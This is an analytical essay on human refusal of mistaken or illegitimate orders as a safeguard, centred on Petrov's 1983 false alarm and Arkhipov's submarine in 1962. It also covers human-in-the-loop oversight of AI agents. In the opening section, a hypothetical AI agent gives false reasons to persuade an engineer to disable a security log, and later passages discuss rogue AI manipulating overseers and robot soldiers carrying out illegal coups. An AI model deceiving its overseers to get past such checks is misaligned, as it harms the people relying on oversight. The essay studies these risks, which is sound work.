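# Human refusal of mistaken or illegitimate orders as a safeguard that automation lacks

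## What refusing an order means, and why it is called a safeguard

Human refusal works as a safeguard when a person in a chain of command, or at the approval step of an automated process, stops something harmful by declining to do what the rules require. Writers on nuclear weapons and military history credit a handful of such refusals with preventing war, massacre or a coup. The idea now matters to ordinary companies too, because many run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and have a person decide whether to approve the steps that need permission. Heads of IT and security increasingly rely on that person's approval as a safeguard, according to the 2026 TechTarget trade-press article *The human in the loop is falling asleep*.

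Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers. It asks an engineer to approve the deletion of an old database, and every automatic check has passed. The engineer happens to know that the payroll office moved its records there last week, which nobody wrote down, and refuses. A month later the agent asks to switch off a security log, which a rule forbids unless an engineer agrees. The agent gives two pages of fluent technical reasons and adds that customers are waiting, so the engineer approves. The reasons were false, and the log would have exposed an intrusion. The engineer caught an error that no rule foresaw, but later allowed a harm that a rule had been blocking. These two cases leave open whether a person in that position lowers or raises the overall risk.

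### Mistaken orders and illegitimate orders

A mistaken order is an order, or a step required by a procedure, that is based on a false belief. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a unit that is mistakenly given the coordinates of its own base as a target. An illegitimate order is one that a person has no right to give, because it is unlawful or helps someone seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the example of a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

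Refusing a mistaken order takes only a fact or a well-founded doubt. Whoever gave the order would normally withdraw it on learning the facts, so a phone call may be enough. Someone who gives an illegitimate order may know the facts and want the act done anyway. Refusing then takes a judgment about authority, often from someone junior who sees a small part of the situation. Anthropic lists questions on which such a judgment might depend: whether the power is gained through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether its holders act openly. A conscript can answer few of these quickly. Some orders are both mistaken and illegitimate, as when a leader with no right to hold power sends in troops because he wrongly believes that a crowd is armed.

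Military law defines a narrower class of manifestly unlawful orders, which are so plainly criminal that obeying them is no defence. The law requires people to refuse these orders. In other celebrated cases, the rules called for compliance, but someone declined on their own judgment to carry out an order or pass it on.

### Refusing to act, withholding a report, arguing a superior round

Retellings of famous refusals often group together acts that have little in common except that they ended well. A soldier who will not fire refuses to act, and the refusal saves lives only if nobody else in the line fires instead. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, declined to pass on a report. He did not control any missiles, so what his decision prevented depends on what his superiors would have done with the alarm. By the usual account, Vasili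 Arkhipov persuaded the captain of a Soviet submarine not to use a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and he may not have broken any rule by doing so.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Petrov's decision as disobedience in a system that favours protocol and efficiency, and ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit disobedience of that kind. The answer depends on which act of disobedience they mean. An engineer can give an operator a switch that halts a launch, but nobody can withhold an alarm once the sensors report directly to the top of the chain of command. Arguing against an order works only if the other party listens to arguments, and a program that simply executes its instructions does not.

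### How a written procedure lets errors through

An order can be mistaken because the people who wrote the procedure did not foresee the case. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how, in industrial plants, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for doing them. This account of the human check is less flattering than most tributes to Petrov. People make the final check partly because nobody worked out how to automate it, and nobody had to show first that people were good at it.

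Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports a case from Scharre's time as a soldier. He and his unit did not shoot a little girl, but he said a robot programmed to comply with the rules of war would have fired at her. Nobody had given a mistaken order, and the shot would have been lawful. The rule was too coarse for the situation, and Scharre asked how anyone would begin to write the right rules in advance.

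Sound procedures also let errors through when their inputs are false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives two examples. CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst, working with AI, had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered, and how it was discovered is not public. Earlier that year, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because the targeting system held outdated data. More checking does not help if every checker reads the same record, but information from outside the procedure does, such as the engineer's knowledge of the payroll files.

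People were involved in both of these processes, and in Minab none of them stopped the strike. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, later changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. A rule now covers an error that none covered before. The claim for human judgment therefore concerns the failures that rules don't yet cover, and designers keep changing which failures those are.

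### The human in the loop, and what that person can do

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve before an automated process can act. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) points out that the phrase began in engineering, where it meant a person who could halt the system, and objects that policymakers have since stretched the vocabulary to move people further from the controls. "On the loop" usually means that the machine proceeds unless a supervisor steps in.

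A person's powers matter more than their place in the diagram. A veto only lets someone stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, while an override lets them allow an action that an automated check has blocked. The engineer used a veto on the database and an override on the security log. Overrides have legitimate uses. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary, and argues that the surgeon should be able to contest the refusal. The paper also acknowledges that human overrides can cause safety problems. Deceiving someone who holds an override can undo a check that had already worked, whereas deceiving someone who holds a veto only gets an action past one check.

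Neither power is worth much without the means to use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework paper by researchers from psychology, law and computer science, Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. An organisation that gives people the responsibility without that control, they write, creates an illusion of human control. Often people have too little time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, calls for a law guaranteeing a human at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exclusions for time-critical defensive systems. It argues that shorter windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Five seconds gives a person time to hesitate but hardly enough to check a fact.

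Even with time and authority, people show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, and Scharre notes that humans were in the loop both times. He also argues that human control helped, because operators saw that the system was malfunctioning and halted it, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. The operators' intervention is on record, but the claim about a fully autonomous version is a reasonable guess, since nobody fielded one.

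The opposite failure is false refusal, which means refusing a valid order that should have been carried out. Scharre mentions the crash of Air France flight 447 as a case in which people trusted the automation too little and intervened unnecessarily. Gaube and colleagues discuss a hospital tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A doctor who dismissed a correct flag from that tool would leave a patient untreated. The harm from false refusals is easy to overlook because an officer who ignores a true alarm, and is lucky that it does not matter, draws little attention.

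### The two claims

Some writers describe human judgment as the last check on failures that nobody specified in advance. Gaube and colleagues report that people across many fields regard human oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard against the risks of AI systems. Scharre's reason is that people can ignore an instruction that makes no sense, while an autonomous system lacks the flexibility to do so. He says that such a system in Petrov's position would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

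The argument about illegitimate orders rests on the number of people needed to carry them out as well as on their judgment. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI workers could remove this obstacle. It describes a government that buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots would then carry out illegal orders. The paper acknowledges that this scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It also requires the designers to leave the conflict unresolved, which they could do by oversight, so the human check could be lost by accident as well as by design.

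The other claim is that the person is the part of the system that can be persuaded. It has most force when the party seeking approval is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorise and works against their attempts to stop it. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the fiftieth request as to the first, while a person may give in to fatigue or flattery. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats human oversight as a new attack surface, a place where an attacker can get in. Persuasion does not require a hostile system. Dylan Walsh, in MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended what it had written. That finding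 concerns the model's behaviour and does not measure how often people give way to such pressure.

The two claims conflict less than they appear to. Scharre says that humans have some inherent resistance to hacking, and his example is a radio order to attack friendly forces, which a soldier would dismiss as a "not-very-clever enemy ruse". A clever ruse would come with a plausible reason, so the disagreement is about how well people resist requests designed to look sensible. Arguing a superior out of a bad order works only because superiors respond to arguments, and a skilled deceiver relies on the same trait.

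### What evidence would bear on them

Stories of refusals that went well cannot settle this. Two rates are needed: how often people refuse when they should, and how often they refuse when they should not. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of telling a faint signal from noise, combines the two. Call the share of bad requests that a reviewer rejects *H*, for hits, and the share of good requests that the same reviewer rejects *F*, for false alarms, which are the false refusals. Let *z* convert a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

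- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the reviewer tells bad requests from good ones;
- the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures how much evidence of trouble the reviewer wants before saying no, and a lower value means a readier refusal.

Accuracy alone does not show how much evidence a person requires to make a decision. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about decision-support software, whose design can shift a user's threshold for evidence without visibly changing performance.

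The third measurement is how both rates change when a skilled persuader tries to sway the reviewer. A hypothetical reviewer who rejects 84% of bad requests and 16% of good ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. A persuader then lowers the rejection rate for bad requests to 50%. If false refusals have also fallen, to about 2%, the reviewer still tells good requests from bad as well as before (*d′* is still about 2) but has become more lenient, so an instruction to be stricter could repair the damage. If false refusals have risen to 50%, the reviewer is guessing. Being stricter would then only block more good work, and the reviewer needs facts from a source that the persuader does not control.

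A convincing account does not necessarily make people more likely to say yes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two possible effects on reviewers who read a long record of an AI system's work. The apparent rigour may make errors harder to catch, or the extra detail may give reviewers so much to verify that they reject sound work more often. The reviewers in that paper are language models, so its results cannot supply figures for human reviewers. Those figures have to come from people under pressure, because how well a reviewer catches honest mistakes is a poor guide to how well the same reviewer handles an opponent who chooses what to show and when to ask.

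## Stanislav Petrov and the false missile alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person catching a machine's error. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites, when its computer reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits his quick thinking with averting nuclear war. There is good evidence that he judged well, but much weaker evidence that a war would otherwise have followed.

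Documents on Soviet nuclear incidents are virtually nonexistent, so historians work from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, as Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Petrov gave many interviews, and his accounts are not always consistent.

### The night of 26 September

The alarm came at a bad time, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 civilians. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise due later that autumn was cover for an invasion.

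The Oko ("eye") satellites were new. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of the launch itself, which might extend the warning to 30 minutes. They sent their data to a computer on the ground, which classified signals as launches or not. Operators could also look at the picture from the sensors.

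In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov describes the night to the BBC's Russian Service thirty years later, recalling a siren and a red screen that showed the word "launch" and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He sat still for a few seconds; in his 1999 interview with the *Washington Post*, which Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) appears to quote, he spoke of 15 seconds of shock. A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

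The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators looking at the picture saw no missiles. According to a newspaper article held by the National Security Archive, Petrov was juggling phones and intercoms while another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job. He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

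Retellings disagree about that phone call. In the BBC's introduction, Petrov decides not to report the launches to his superiors, but later in the same article he calls them. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. Podvig, one of those colleagues, later gave a more coherent account, in which the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, it apparently reached the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Forden and colleagues had already raised this possibility in their 2000 article, because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information. So Petrov probably told his superiors that an alarm they had already received was false, rather than withholding it from them.

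### How sunlight came to look like five missiles

The Oko satellites observed the American missile fields at a grazing angle from almost 32,000 km above northern Europe. At that angle, a rising missile stood out against black space, and the long stretch of air between the ground and the satellite absorbed most of the reflected sunlight.

Forden and colleagues worked out how this arrangement could have failed. At the moment of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base would have been above much of the absorbing air, and near the autumn equinox they could have reflected far more light into the sensors than usual. The computer registered launches as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight.

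They call this a guess, but it agrees with what little is known of the official inquiry. Podvig writes that a high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The system had been in service for less than a year, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment in that time. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that it could always see the missile fields from two angles, at least one of them free of reflections. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events.

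### Why he called it false

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. The strongest was that the system reported only five missiles. He understood that the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, and five missiles would have left most Soviet forces able to retaliate. He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though tensions were high that autumn.

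RFE/RL says that ground radars were still not corroborating the launches minutes later. But a radar that gives 15 minutes' warning of a missile whose flight takes about 30 would detect nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes an interview in which Petrov said he called his command after two minutes. If so, the lack of radar confirmation gave him no evidence either way. The operators who saw no missiles on the satellite picture were a better source, and they are probably the people whom the BBC calls "satellite radar operators". But their picture came from the same sensors as the alarm, so it could reveal a mistake in the computer's processing but not every fault in the sensors.

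Petrov also distrusted the system, which the Soviet military had accepted for service only in December 1982 and which had produced false alarms before. The strength of the alert added to his doubts. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances.

The last reason Petrov gave was that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers taught to give and obey orders. He said that another officer on that shift would have raised the alarm, though nobody can test this claim.

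Petrov was not certain that the alarm was false. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told the *Washington Post*, in a passage reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Thirty years after the alarm, he said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50.

That was probably too gloomy. A readout of "highest" reliability presumably describes how well a signal matches the pattern of a launch. The chance that an attack is under way also depends on how rare attacks are and how often the system makes mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an attack comes on one night in 100,000, the system always detects it, and a false alarm of this strength comes on one night in 1,000. Then only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If only one attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while false alarms always show a handful, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Petrov's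 first two reasons amount to an informal version of this calculation, and both rest on knowledge about wars that was not in the satellite's signal.

The right decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *M* the harm done by dismissing a real attack, and *W* the harm done by confirming a false one. Dismissing the alarm is better when *p* × *M* is less than (1 − *p*) × *W*. At Petrov's estimate of 50-50, that holds if *M* is less than *W*. Both depend on what Moscow would have done with a confirmed alarm.

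### Would Moscow have launched?

Many writers think the Soviet Union would have retaliated if Petrov had reported an attack. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, argued that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in the United States, agrees in *Salvific User Error*, a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*. According to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, which quotes the article at length, he writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, given the tension between Moscow and Washington.

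Podvig disputes the assumption behind the popular version, that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, meaning that it would fire as soon as its sensors detected an attack. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he wrote that the American system works that way, but that Soviet planners expected to absorb a strike and then retaliate with whatever survived. They planned this way because the country had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time, and because they did not need most of their weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

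Podvig sets out the steps between an alarm and a launch. A warning from Petrov's centre went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff. If the General Staff accepted it, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to send a "preliminary command", without which the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation that the attack was real, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The sunlight on clouds that set off the 1983 alarm would not have produced any. Even after confirmation, the leaders could choose not to respond.

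Earlier false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 the system processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as if it were real. Neither alarm triggered the retaliation procedure.

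This argument has gaps. Much of what Podvig knows about the procedure comes from memoirs and interviews with people who helped design it, and we can't tell from a written procedure what frightened leaders would do. He acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch on warning, although he thinks it would have been extremely risky. The preliminary command was also not especially hard to issue, because it was not a launch order. Sending it by mistake in the autumn of 1983 would have brought Soviet forces a step closer to firing. It would also have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions, as part of backup arrangements that included the Perimeter system. In 2022 Podvig called it certain that the officers above Petrov would have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but by 2025 he called it likely.

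His account is still much better supported than the popular one, whose defenders argue mainly from the mood of the time. If he is right, both *M* and *W* are smaller. Confirming a false alarm would probably not have started a war, because the General Staff would have waited for explosions that never came. Dismissing a real attack would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because its forces were meant to retaliate after being hit. Orlando exaggerates the risk when he writes that Petrov staked his country's ability to strike back on an educated guess, and the tributes to Petrov also exaggerate what he prevented. Petrov knew less than historians do now, and even now, as Podvig says, nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm.

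### Was it disobedience?

The BBC calls Petrov's decision a breach of his instructions and a dereliction of duty. PIR Center, a Russian think tank whose article is hostile to the whole legend, similarly says that a duty officer's job was not to analyse the situation but to report an alarm to the main warning centre, which would check it against other sensors. Forden and colleagues, however, say that Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it. But the BBC also says that the decision rested with the duty officer, who had to base it on the computer's readouts.

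So giving an assessment was probably part of Petrov's job, and any breach lay in what he based it on. The protocol treated the operators watching the picture as a support service, but Petrov gave weight to what they saw and to his own doubts about the computer. PIR Center objects that he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' information, and in others that their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide. Both statements can be true, in which case he did his job using evidence that the rules told him to leave out.

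Petrov's punishment does not settle whether he disobeyed orders, because accounts of the reason for it differ. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says he was reprimanded for not following protocol. Petrov told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for flaws in a system rushed into service.

Petrov could not stop the alarm from travelling up the chain. He could only send a second opinion after it. Podvig thinks this still took courage, because the satellites' designers were particularly proud of having computers rather than people make the assessment.

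A less famous Soviet episode is a clearer case of refusal outside procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. According to Podvig, only one centre obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The centres were staffed by the kind of soldier who Petrov thought would simply obey. Roughly 29 refusals out of 30 is the closest this history comes to a measured rate of catching mistaken orders, but nobody knows how many of those centres would also have ignored a genuine order.

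### The American alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980

On 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD, the North American air-defence command, of a Soviet missile attack with a stated probability of 99.9%. The new radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. According to Orlando, quoted by RTVI, the station corrected the error before NORAD informed the president. Orlando uses the case as evidence for human judgment, but in his account nobody defied an instruction.

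The alarm of 9 November 1979 went further, and missile crews in the United States strapped themselves into their chairs after receiving warning of a massive Soviet strike. Someone had loaded a training tape simulating such an attack into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado. American leaders discovered the mistake when they checked the raw data from the warning satellites, none of which showed a launch. Forden and colleagues say that this check was part of the standard procedure for assessing a threat. It worked because the tape had put false information into the computer but had not changed the satellites' raw data.

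In June 1980, a faulty computer chip filled American warning displays with false and changing counts of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the displays against satellite and radar reports, which showed no attack, and stood the crews down.

Procedural cross-checks therefore caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and the 1960 alarm ended with a correction from its source. People did the checking each time and may have needed good sense to do it well, but the rules allowed or required them to check. A program could also compare a display with the raw data behind it, if its designers had thought to include that comparison.

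Russia had a similar false alarm in January 1995, when its radars identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile fired from a submarine. Western analysts believe that Russian leaders ruled out a large attack because their satellites, some of the same type that had raised the false alarm in 1983, showed no launches from the American missile fields. No sensor in either case was reliable enough on its own, and Petrov had no second satellite to consult in 1983.

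### Petrov in the debate about AI

Writers on AI have cited Petrov for years. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) describes him settling into the commander's chair in his bunker. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cite his case to warn against automated retaliation, and argue that the false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI system had been in control. This is true of a system with the authority to launch on a satellite signal, but no officer or machine at Serpukhov-15 had that authority in 1983. The computer there was already automated, and it could only send the alarm up the chain of command.

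Chatham House makes a narrower point, which holds despite the doubts about the popular version. It argues that a false positive from a neural network could be devastating because it is hard to explain how these networks reach their decisions. Petrov could question the alarm because he knew how many missiles the computer had counted and how many checks the signal had passed, and he could ask people what they saw in the picture. An operator who receives only a conclusion has less to question. Petrov's checks were suited to detecting a malfunction rather than deliberate deception, since a deceiver would have supplied the confirmation that he found missing.

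Orlando makes a broader argument, drawing on the nuclear strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider. Faster missiles are cutting that time, in some cases to about three minutes, which tempts governments to automate their response. Orlando thinks automation would remove the doubt, fear and caution that make people slow to retaliate. He would let AI help with intelligence and data analysis but not with the decision to launch.

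Some of his evidence is weak. He cites simulations in which most of the language models tested escalated a conflict, even from a neutral start. These results are a reason not to give those models command of weapons, but the simulations did not test whether a model can recognise a false alarm. He also cites GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning as evidence that AI copes badly with new situations, but this is weak evidence about models released since 2023.

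Orlando concedes at the end that no ban on automated launch could be verified with confidence, and that a potential attacker who suspects retaliation will be automatic is less likely to attack. These points are compatible with his praise of human hesitation because they concern a different danger. Automatic retaliation may discourage a deliberate attack and still make accidental war more likely, and Petrov's case bears only on the risk of accidental war.

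In a 2026 article, the Irregular Warfare Center asks whether the world is dismantling the "human margin" that stopped 1983 from being the last year of recorded history. If Podvig is right, much of that margin came from a procedure that made the General Staff wait for explosions. A government could keep or abandon such a rule whether people or machines read the sensors.

Vladimir Putin spoke about Petrov at the Valdai forum, an annual conference in Russia, on 1 October 2026. According to *Человек против алгоритма* (2026), a report by the state-funded outlet Life.ru, he said that people cannot analyse a situation as fast as machines but have intuition and can make non-obvious decisions that prove to be the only right ones. He gave Petrov as his example. Petrov did speak of a gut feeling, but he could explain most of his reasons, and within about a year Soviet engineers had built equipment to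 address one of them, the need for a second source.

Russia's nuclear doctrine has meanwhile moved closer to the danger Putin described. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that Russia may still follow its older practice of waiting. If it does not, an officer in Petrov's post today could affect the outcome far more than Petrov did.

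## Vasili Arkhipov and the nuclear torpedo of 1962

Unlike Petrov, who controlled no weapons, the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo. On the evening of 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the submarine, which had lost contact with Moscow. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, seems to have ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Many writers credit Vasili Arkhipov, a staff officer aboard, with stopping him. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to a launch and Arkhipov alone refused. The men who were on the mission describe a less formal event, in which Arkhipov calmed a frightened captain.

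### The hunt for B-59

Four diesel submarines of the Soviet navy's 69th brigade left their Arctic base on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, put each nuclear torpedo's yield at about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The American crews chasing the submarines did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. After President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October, Moscow told the four captains to stop short of the island and patrol in secret.

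The boats were not suited to warm water. Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, gave his only known public account of the voyage at a Moscow conference 35 years later. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C near the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal level, and drinking water ran short. Seals and valves broke, letting in seawater. Sailors fainted, rested for a while and went back to work.

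A diesel submarine has to come up for air to run its engines and recharge its batteries. One American tactic, called "hunt to exhaustion", was to follow a submarine until its batteries ran out. The Americans also dropped practice depth charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, as a signal to surface. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the State Department had sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry an explanation of this signal, but the submarine captains say the explanation never reached them.

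The charges were also louder than the procedure intended. At a 2002 conference in Havana, John Peterson, a retired American captain, explained that sailors on the destroyers had found the signals feeble. They packed the grenades into toilet-paper tubes, which held the pins in place until the cardboard dissolved, so the grenades exploded deep down, next to the submarines. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, recounts this in his 2012 introduction to an issue of the Cold War International History Project Bulletin.

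Radio contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public broadcasts. They knew from these that the situation was tense, but Arkhipov said they learned how close war had been only when they got home, where an admiral told them nobody had expected them to come back alive.

### What the captain was allowed to do

Accounts of the captains' orders differ. Arkhipov quoted one clause of the written instructions, which allowed a captain to use conventional weapons on an order from the head of the navy or if the submarine came under armed attack. The clause does not mention the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive says the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, while Blanton's introduction says they had orders to use it if war broke out.

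Nikolai Shumkov, who commanded B-130, another of the four boats, described a much stricter rule. He told a Russian newspaper in 2002 that only the defence minister could authorise the use of a nuclear torpedo. The order would have come by radio, and the political officer, the Communist Party's representative on board, would have checked the decoded message before anyone fired. M. P. Komarov quotes this interview in his 2022 history *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis") and agrees that no captain had the right to launch without Moscow's approval.

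Shumkov is an imperfect witness on this. He said that only the head of the navy could release even ordinary torpedoes, omitting the exception for an armed attack. He also denied that anything like the B-59 incident had happened on any of the boats. Yet Burr and Blanton, following a book by the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen, report that Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later assured his men he had never meant to fire it, because the blast would have destroyed B-130 as well.

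Under most of these versions, Savitsky had no authority to fire. He had received no order to do so, and his hull had not been breached. The version about an outbreak of war would have given him more discretion, because he thought a war might have started and could not check. A launch order from him would therefore have been mistaken and probably unauthorised. Anyone who opposed it would have been upholding the rules, so B-59 is an awkward example of refusal outside procedure. A lock that opened only after a hull breach would also have prevented a launch that evening.

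### The order under water

The story first became public in 1995, when the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published an article based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who had led the nine-man radio-intercept team on B-59. Mozgovoi's 2002 book gave a fuller version. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes about four hours of underwater pursuit with only the emergency lights working. Orlov recalls that the explosions next to the hull felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer, and that officers on duty fainted one after another. Then came an explosion stronger than the earlier ones, and the crew thought they were finished.

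Savitsky was exhausted and had failed to reach the General Staff. In Orlov's account, he lost his temper, called for the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started above and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not report what either man told Savitsky or mention a vote.

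Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of B-59's torpedoes, remembered the underwater order differently in a 2012 memoir, which Komarov quotes at length. He wrote that before the submarine surfaced, Savitsky told him to prepare the stern tubes, which held ordinary homing torpedoes for self-defence. When Leonenko passed this on, the lieutenant in the torpedo compartment froze. A petty officer named Kalita protested that this was war, and that they ought to be at home, where their fiancées were waiting. Leonenko swore at them, and they prepared the tubes at once. Kalita's protest is the closest any subordinate comes to open refusal in these accounts.

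### The order on the surface

In Leonenko's version, the nuclear torpedo became an issue only after B-59 had surfaced. Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signalman climbed to the bridge at the top of the conning tower. American aircraft flew in low with their searchlights on, firing their guns so loudly that men in the control room below could not hear one another. Savitsky ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare torpedo tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2.

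Savitsky could not go below yet, because a captain is the last to leave the bridge and the signalman had got stuck in the hatch with his lamp. While Savitsky waited, Arkhipov noticed an American ship signalling to them by searchlight and cancelled the dive. The crew signalled back that B-59 belonged to the Soviet Union and told the Americans to stop their provocation. The firing and the low passes ended some time later.

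Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, gave a similar account in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive. According to the Archive's summary (2022), Ketov said that Savitsky had panicked, convinced that war with the United States had begun. He said that Arkhipov saw the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and that the command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov had been on a different submarine, so he must have heard this from someone else.

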